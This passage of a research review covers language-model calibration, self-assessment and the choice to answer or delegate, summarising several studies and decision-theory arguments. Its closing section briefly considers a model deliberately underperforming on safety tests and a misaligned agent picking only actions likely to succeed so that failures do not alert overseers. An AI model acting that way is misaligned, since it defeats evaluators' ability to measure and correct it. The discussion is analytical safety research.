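Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one paragraph from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence as a percentage. The table compares it with a model rewarded only for right answers, and with a separate model trained to rate that model's answers. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and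 calibration error.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate rater | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error equal to its error rate in both columns, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated nearly 100% confidence on every question would produce the same results. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than before training, but only because it got more questions right.

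The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. On the six other benchmarks, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, the model separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large. The forecasts from whole runs showed the same pattern on a new exam, with good AUROC but poor calibration. The benchmark figures are averages over all six, so the model may have done much worse on some of them.

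In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration reward lowered calibration error on mathematics benchmarks from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first learned from 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because training on the examples had overwritten some of what the model knew.

### Learning which questions to hand over

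In those experiments the model stated its confidence after answering. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide beforehand whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. Their method runs as follows:

1. Let the model attempt each training question five times.
2. Label the question "solve" or "delegate". In mathematics, one right answer in five is enough for "solve". Science questions are multiple-choice and easier to guess, so they need three.
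3. Train the model to choose the right label from the question alone.
4. Let the trained model attempt the test questions five times, and compare its choices with these new results.

The last step is necessary because training the judgement can change the ability.

The researchers compared two ways to do the third step. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct label, either alone or after a written rationale. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own rationale and choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The Qwen3 models initially chose "solve" for almost everything, so reinforcement learning had no differing choices to compare. The researchers therefore began with questions on which sixteen tries had produced both choices.

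Accuracy would be a poor measure of these choices, because a model that can solve most questions gets a high score by never delegating. Yang and colleagues instead use Macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "solve" and another for "delegate". The "solve" score combines the share of the model's "solve" choices that were right with the share of the questions it could solve that it chose to solve. The "delegate" score does the same for the questions it should delegate. Each score has a maximum of 1. A model that can solve 75 of 100 questions and always chooses "solve" scores 0.86 for solving and 0 for delegating, so its Macro-F1 is 0.43.

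The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. The last column compares the model's accuracy after training with its accuracy before.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Solving ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, labels alone | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, with the model's own rationales | 0.65 | 95% |
| Supervised, with a larger model's rationales | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

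Training on labels alone ruined the model's ability to solve problems. On science questions, the model's choices increasingly matched the original labels as training went on, but its ability to solve the questions collapsed, so it was learning labels that no longer described what it could do. Reinforcement learning preserved the model's ability, even on individual questions. Across eight combinations of model, training subject and test subject, 4.5% of the labels changed, less than the roughly 5.4% that would have changed from repeatedly sampling an unchanged model.

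The contrast in the table overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update changed the weights more. Training on labels alone also did much less damage to Qwen3-8B, which kept 89% of its mathematical ability and scored 0.76, compared with 0.77 for reinforcement learning. A later comparison used supervised methods tuned to protect solving ability. The best of them reached 0.75 for Qwen3-4B on mathematics without losing ability, while reinforcement learning reached 0.85. The lead was smaller than in the table, but it appeared for both models and both subjects in that comparison.

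The "solve" label also overstates competence, because a question counts as solvable if any of five attempts is right. A model with a 20% chance of answering a mathematics question correctly will get at least one right answer in five attempts 67% of the time, so most such questions get the label. An agent with only one attempt at each would fail four out of five of them.

Some of the improvement came from recognising which group a question belonged to. The mathematics test mixed 300 primary-school word problems, 100 competition problems and 90 problems from a harder competition, so a model could score well by attempting the first group and delegating the last. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions to attempt or delegate within each group. Qwen3-4B's shuffled decisions scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.80 for its real ones. About two thirds of the rise from 0.51 could therefore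 come from knowing how often to delegate in each group, while the rest required telling apart questions within a group.

### From one subject to another

For a broad agent, the most important test of trained self-assessment is how it performs on subjects outside the training. Yang and colleagues tested each of their models on the subjects the others were trained on, and on 722 Python problems. The table gives Macro-F1 for reinforcement learning.

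| Tested on | Model | No training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Science | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Python | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Python | Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Models trained on science did almost as well on mathematics as models trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics transferred less reliably to science. After that training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on science, while delegating at random at a suitable overall rate scored 0.50. The mathematics test may be easy to transfer to because its questions range from school arithmetic to competition problems, so a model can do well by detecting large differences in difficulty. The science questions come from a single exam and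 probably differ less obviously in difficulty.

The Python scores look strong against a low baseline, since the untrained models delegated at most two of the 722 problems. Of the problems the trained models delegated, they would have failed 80% to 87%, but they delegated too few. Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics delegated 58 problems, of which it would have failed about 46. It also failed about 188 of the problems it kept, so it caught only about 20% of its failures. The other three trained models caught between 26% and 35%.

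These models might have learned only which problems are hard for language models in general. To check, the researchers had the Qwen models and OLMoE, a small model from another developer, each attempt every Python problem 32 times. A Qwen model's choices still correlated with its own success rate, at 0.22 to 0.32, after controlling for OLMoE's success rate. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the Qwen model's own. The choices therefore contain information that OLMoE's results don't.

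This is better evidence of self-knowledge than we have for most untrained models, but one small model is a rough measure of general difficulty. A stricter comparison would use the average of many models, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* did, or a nearly identical model.

### From one kind of question to another

Self-assessment can also carry over from one kind of question about the agent to another. For example, an agent trained to predict whether it will succeed might also get better at estimating how likely its answer is to change when a question is reworded.

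Zeng and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of question, including "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" and "Will this edit change your answer?" They trained models on roughly 100 public datasets and tested them on four others. They scored each model by how far it beat a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. With accuracy alone, a model whose answers change after 5% of edits could score 95% by always predicting no change.

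Reinforcement learning on all the question types together raised the overall score of each of the three models in the main comparison. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a single type, it often improved on others too, but the gains were uneven and depended on which type was used. After supervised training on the same data, performance collapsed on question types outside the training set, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

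The same study also tested transfer between less similar tasks. The models trained only on long conversations, where they predicted how a judge would rate their later behaviour if somebody edited an earlier turn. This training helped Llama-3.1-8B and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on the short questions of the main test but made Qwen3-8B worse.

Two studies found that supervised training can do serious harm where reinforcement learning doesn't. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already produces, which may disturb its other abilities less than training it to copy text from elsewhere. But P(IK) was supervised and could still rank unfamiliar kinds of question better than chance, so supervised training doesn't always fail on new material.

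*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) examines how such training changes Llama-3.1-8B, using two tasks. In the first, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with how uncertain it was between the answer options when it answered directly. In the second, it chose whether to answer or defer. Training on the second task alone also improved the model's stated confidence, although the training labels contained no percentages. When the researchers altered the model's activations along directions related to certainty, its stated confidence changed while its accuracy stayed largely the same.

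The paper concludes that the model already has a signal of uncertainty and that training connects it to reports and decisions. If so, training could work in many domains at once, because it would not have to teach the model about each one. But the signal's weaknesses would remain. In this study, the stated confidence had to match the model's uncertainty, not its rate of success, so better access to the signal won't help in a domain where the model is consistently wrong.

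### How far apart the domains are

Mathematics, science and Python are different subjects, but they are similar as tests of self-assessment. Every question is short and self-contained, and a program or an answer key can mark it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 429 of the 700 science questions are in physics or chemistry, where many problems are calculations. Questions in all three subjects also show similar signs that they may be hard, such as many conditions or a competition style.

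Qwen3-4B clearly learned to respond to such signs. On another set of competition problems, which it had not trained on, it chose to solve 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. This transfer is useful, but it is between domains where tasks that look hard usually are hard. The uneven abilities of language models cause trouble when a task's apparent difficulty is misleading, as with a counting task that looks trivial but is hard for the model.

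None of these transfer tests used tasks that take hours, depend on tools or lack an agreed answer. The studies that trained agents on the final outcomes of long tasks tested them mostly in simulated environments or on further benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues note that their test leaves out long contexts, tools, memory and changing user goals. The evidence so far therefore suggests that self-assessment transfers between similar kinds of exam question, and that ranking transfers better than calibration. There is little evidence on whether it would transfer for an agent that moves from debugging to organic synthesis to accounting.

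A test of open-ended transfer could start with the design of *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), which trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on general exam questions, school mathematics and trivia, first separately and then together. It then tested them on other benchmarks, including medicine and law. The study used two tasks, stating confidence in one answer and comparing confidence between two questions. This design can show whether more varied training helps, and whether a gain depends on the subject or on the form of the question.

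The test domains would have to be much further apart, though, and someone other than the trainers should choose them after training has ended. They should include long tasks that use tools and work that only experts can grade. They should also include tasks that look easier or harder than they are, so that a forecaster can't succeed just by judging how difficult a task looks.

The most telling test would be to change the agent and keep the tasks the same. Suppose an agent passes 80% of a set of accounting tasks with a spreadsheet program and 30% without it. If researchers take the program away, the agent's average forecast of its own success should fall by about 50 percentage points. An agent that has only learned to recognize hard tasks would give nearly the same forecasts both times. Researchers could also change the agent by training it in a new skill, provided they gave it no examples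 of forecasts about that skill.

Researchers should report results for each domain separately. Since ranking seems to carry over better than calibration, they could also measure how many graded tasks from a new domain the agent needs before its forecasts there are accurate. If its ranking is already good, a hundred results might be enough to correct the overall level of its forecasts. If its ranking is also poor, the agent has to learn to assess itself in that domain from scratch.

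## Acting on self-assessment

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on what the agent will do with it. Suppose an agent gains g if it succeeds at a task and loses l if it fails, and that handing the task to somebody else is worth d. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

p × g − (1 − p) × l

on average. This is more than d exactly when

p > (d + l) / (g + l)

With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and no value in delegating, the threshold is 0.9. An agent that gives itself a 92% chance of success will attempt the task and expect to gain 0.2. If its true chance is 60%, it will lose 3 per task on average. The exam penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed follows the same rule, with g = 1 and d = 0.

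A wrong estimate does harm only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. The average loss is then (g + l) times the distance between the true chance of success and the threshold, or 10 × 0.3 = 3 in this example. An agent that estimates its chance at 85% when the true chance is 30% has made a bigger error, but it loses nothing because its estimate is still below the threshold and it declines the task.

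A broad agent faces many thresholds, unlike an agent with one job, which may face only one. If it drafts a letter that the user will read before sending, a failure might do a quarter as much harm as a success does good, which puts the threshold at 0.2. If it deletes old backups, a failure might do 99 times as much harm as a success does good, which puts the threshold at 0.99. Such an agent needs probabilities that are accurate wherever the threshold falls, so ranking tasks well by their chance of success isn't enough.

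The value of delegating depends on the helper. Suppose the helper succeeds with probability h and charges k, and that its failures cost as much as the agent's own. The rule then becomes

p > h − k / (g + l)

If an agent gains 1 when a task succeeds and loses 9 when it fails, it should attempt the task itself only if its chance of success is above 90%. Having a helper who succeeds 95% of the time and charges 0.2 raises that threshold to 93%. Delegating to a helper who succeeds only 80% of the time would lose money on average, so the agent should leave the task alone unless its own chance is above 90%. An agent therefore has to judge its helpers' competence as well as its own.

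### When to keep thinking

An agent can also put more effort into a task before it commits itself. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this choice around 1990 under the name of metareasoning. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, describe it as the study of the cost, value and control of computation when resources are limited. The basic idea is that further thinking or checking is worth

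(expected value of the best choice afterwards) − (value of the best choice now) − (cost)

Suppose an agent has drafted a program and can either submit it or withdraw it. Submitting a correct program gains 1, submitting a faulty one loses 9, and withdrawing gains or loses nothing. Before deciding, the agent could run a test that passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones.

| Chance that the draft is correct | Best choice now | Value now | Value with the test, before its cost | Most the test is worth |
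|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Withdraw | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 99% | Submit | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

A test is most useful when its result could change the agent's decision. If the agent estimates a 30% chance that its draft is correct, a pass would raise that only to 67%, so it would withdraw the draft whatever the result. If it starts at 80%, a pass would raise the chance to 95%, which is high enough to make submitting worthwhile.

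Overconfidence therefore leads an agent both to submit bad work and to skip checks that could catch it. If an agent believes 99% of its drafts are correct when only 80% are, it won't give up 0.1 to run the test, and it will lose 1 per task by submitting its drafts unchecked. With the test it would have gained 0.3. Estimating a check's value also takes computation, so in practice the agent needs a simple rule, perhaps based on how often similar checks have changed its decision.

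Ji and colleagues argue that monitoring counts as metacognition only when its result is available for later evaluation or control, and that much work on language models studies only the models' self-reports. Whether models use their self-knowledge is a separate empirical question.

### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking for confidence ratings. He adapted experiments in which animals can skip trials they are unsure about. A model first answered a set of difficult questions to provide a baseline. It then played a game with an imaginary teammate. The prompt contained 50 earlier questions, the model's answers, and whether the teammate had got each question right. For each new question, the model could answer or delegate to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers.

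A correct answer in this game earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, so g = 1, l = 0 and d is the teammate's success rate. The model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's.

A model might also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman's main measure is therefore the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it was right at baseline, controlling for surface cues including topic, answer type, question length and the share of non-alphabetic characters. For the science questions he also controlled for human difficulty ratings, and for some models he added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

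Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, although many correlations were statistically significant and newer models tended to do better. At a correlation of 0.3, a model that knows half the answers and delegates half the questions would answer about 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it doesn't. With a teammate who is also right half the time, the team would score 57.5%, compared with 50% for either player alone.

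Baseline correctness is a demanding standard for judging a model's decisions, because the model's internal signal may predict correctness poorly. Ackerman also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities over the answer options, which measures its uncertainty. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so some models used their internal signal moderately well even though it was weak.

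The models also used misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, even though they did better than average on such questions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave reasons for its choices without being asked, including invented scores for its earlier answers, 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

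Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. The problem was partly that models set poor thresholds for delegating, which can lose points even when a model ranks its answers fairly well. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on these experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little.

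A model that is undecided between A, B and C may also be more likely to output the symbol for "delegate" simply because those answers compete with each other. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model only chose whether to answer and saw the question again later. The effect shrank, but most of the selected models still showed it.

A second game tested whether models can anticipate what they would say. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. For comparison, he told it that the answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, explanations such as random guessing didn't fit the results. The models that did well at this game were not always those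 that did well at delegating, so a model's ability to predict its answers may be partly separate from its ability to judge whether they are right.

### Rational choices from inflated beliefs

An agent may take on tasks it then fails because its estimates of its own competence are wrong or because it ignores them. Barkan and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong estimates, based on the contract experiment, where each program could win or lose a dollar.

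The researchers grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, then found the confidence threshold in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. An agent that maximised its expected profit would use a threshold of 0.5, but the models generally used higher thresholds, which suggests risk aversion.

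Barkan and colleagues then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars. If the threshold is 0.7 when the agent has nothing, losing the first dollar must matter 2.3 times as much to it as gaining one. The calculated values rose with wealth for every model, as they should for a rational agent. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, and that those chances were too high.

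The second part of this analysis is weaker than it looks. The equation can be rearranged as

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so for any threshold between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar has positive value, every extra dollar does. The values would have risen with wealth however odd the thresholds were. The evidence for rationality is therefore that each model kept to a threshold, and for some models even this is easy. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero already predicts 95% of its decisions. The finding means more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came to accept only about half.

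The models also stated their chance of success just before their decision, in the same reply, so they may have chosen whatever fitted that percentage. Because every contract had the same stakes, the experiment couldn't show whether models raise their threshold when the penalty for failure is larger.

### Scores that models ignore

In the ninth experiment of MIRROR, Wang reaches the opposite diagnosis. Each task had two parts from different domains, and for each part a model could do the work itself, use a tool or defer. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median in an earlier test. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model did itself and got wrong. The table gives the average over 16 models.

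| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 0.600 |
| The model sees its scores by domain | 0.605 |
| It sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program routes weak domains elsewhere | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no detectable difference to the rate, while routing cut it by 76%. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, since models that have the information still don't act on it.

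The large drop, however, follows almost automatically from how confident failures are defined. A part counts as a confident failure only if it belongs to a weak domain and the model does it alone, which is what the router prevents. If somebody picked domains at random, called them weak and routed them away, the rate in those domains would fall too. In a further analysis, full routing of weak domains brought the rate to exactly zero. The 76% figure also comes from comparing different mixtures of tasks, because one of the three set-ups had no routing condition. Within each of the other two, the rate fell by about 60%.

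Overall success is a fairer measure because it includes the results of the work handed to the helper. If the helper gets half of that work right, which is about what Wang observed, routing raises success from 0.373 to 0.475. A perfect helper would raise it to 0.723. The router handed over about half of the parts, so these numbers imply that the models would have got about 30% of those parts right. Any helper that did better than that would raise the success rate, though the improvement might not justify the helper's cost.

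The lack of response to the scores is harder to interpret. A model given a score of 40% for a domain may still misclassify the current task as one of the easy ones, which would be a monitoring error. Attempting a task with a 40% chance of success can also be the right choice if failure does little harm or the helper is less likely to succeed. The instruction produced a significant improvement, so the models were able to use the scores. Wang acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether self-knowledge is unavailable inside the model when it chooses, or available but unused.

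### Separating the two faults

Telling the faults apart requires the model's stated confidence, its decisions and its results under different stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected all three. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100.

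The models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't make a question harder. But their decisions barely changed either, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence in deciding. This is surprising given that Barkan and colleagues saw models act cautiously when only single dollars were at stake. The tasks and prompts differed, though, and the contract experiment gave models a history of their own failures.

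The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled so that a wrong answer loses about one point whatever the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
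|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The improvement between the last two columns is what the model lost by not acting on its own estimates. Any remaining loss comes from inaccurate estimates, because an agent with accurate ones would score at least zero, the score for declining every question. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss was a failure of control. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have avoided only about 40% of its loss by acting on its stated confidence, and inflated confidence accounts for the rest. All ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so both diagnoses are partly right, in proportions that differ between models.

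GPT-5-nano's confidence is so low that the threshold makes it decline nearly every question. That is a sensible policy on an exam where it is usually wrong, so its good score in the last column doesn't show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also caution that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief that guides its choices.

Other evidence suggests that control does not fail completely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as the other predictors they tested, which included features of the question's wording.

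The researchers then intervened in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred one only slightly. The difference between its average activations on the two groups gave a direction. Adding this direction to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

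This shows that the direction affects the choice, but it may not be a pure measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction probably also partly reflects the model's inclination to abstain. A direction learned in the first round, before the model could abstain, would have been a cleaner test. They chose the second round because they wanted to study the signal as it operates during the decision.

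In a final experiment, they told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied. The models used their confidence to follow this instruction. In the penalty experiment, the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Perhaps models can apply a threshold better than they can derive one from the stakes. Researchers could test this by giving the same models two versions of the same questions, one with a penalty of 9 points and one with an instruction to decline below 90% confidence. The best policy is the same in both. If only the second version changes the models' behaviour, a harness could calculate the threshold for them, but it would still need accurate confidence estimates.

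### Better help and better-chosen harm

Accurate self-knowledge lets an agent ask for help before it does damage. Suppose an agent will fail 20 of its 100 tasks, and its supervisor has time to review only 20. She will see about four of the failures if she picks tasks at random, but all 20 if the agent ranks its tasks perfectly by likelihood of failure and she reviews the top 20. The agent has to ask before it attempts an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

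The ability to predict its own failures would also help an agent that somebody is misusing, or one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In many such cases, a failed attempt may alert the people who could stop the agent. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent with this ability could restrict itself to actions likely to succeed.

Overconfidence currently gives some protection against risks such as a model deliberately scoring below its true ability on a safety test. To hit a chosen score, the model would have to know which questions it could answer, and Barkan and colleagues expect an overconfident model to fall noticeably short of its target. They add that calibration could improve rapidly, so evaluators should keep measuring it. Ackerman is also concerned that a system with private information about itself would be harder to predict and control.

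This protection is a poor reason to keep agents ignorant of their limits, since that ignorance also causes accidents in ordinary use. Developers may be able to avoid part of the trade-off by keeping the competence profile outside the agent. A router or supervisor can use a record of past results to decide which tasks need help, without showing the agent its chances of success. This design would lose any information about a particular task that only the agent can detect, and it would not protect against an operator who misuses the whole system.
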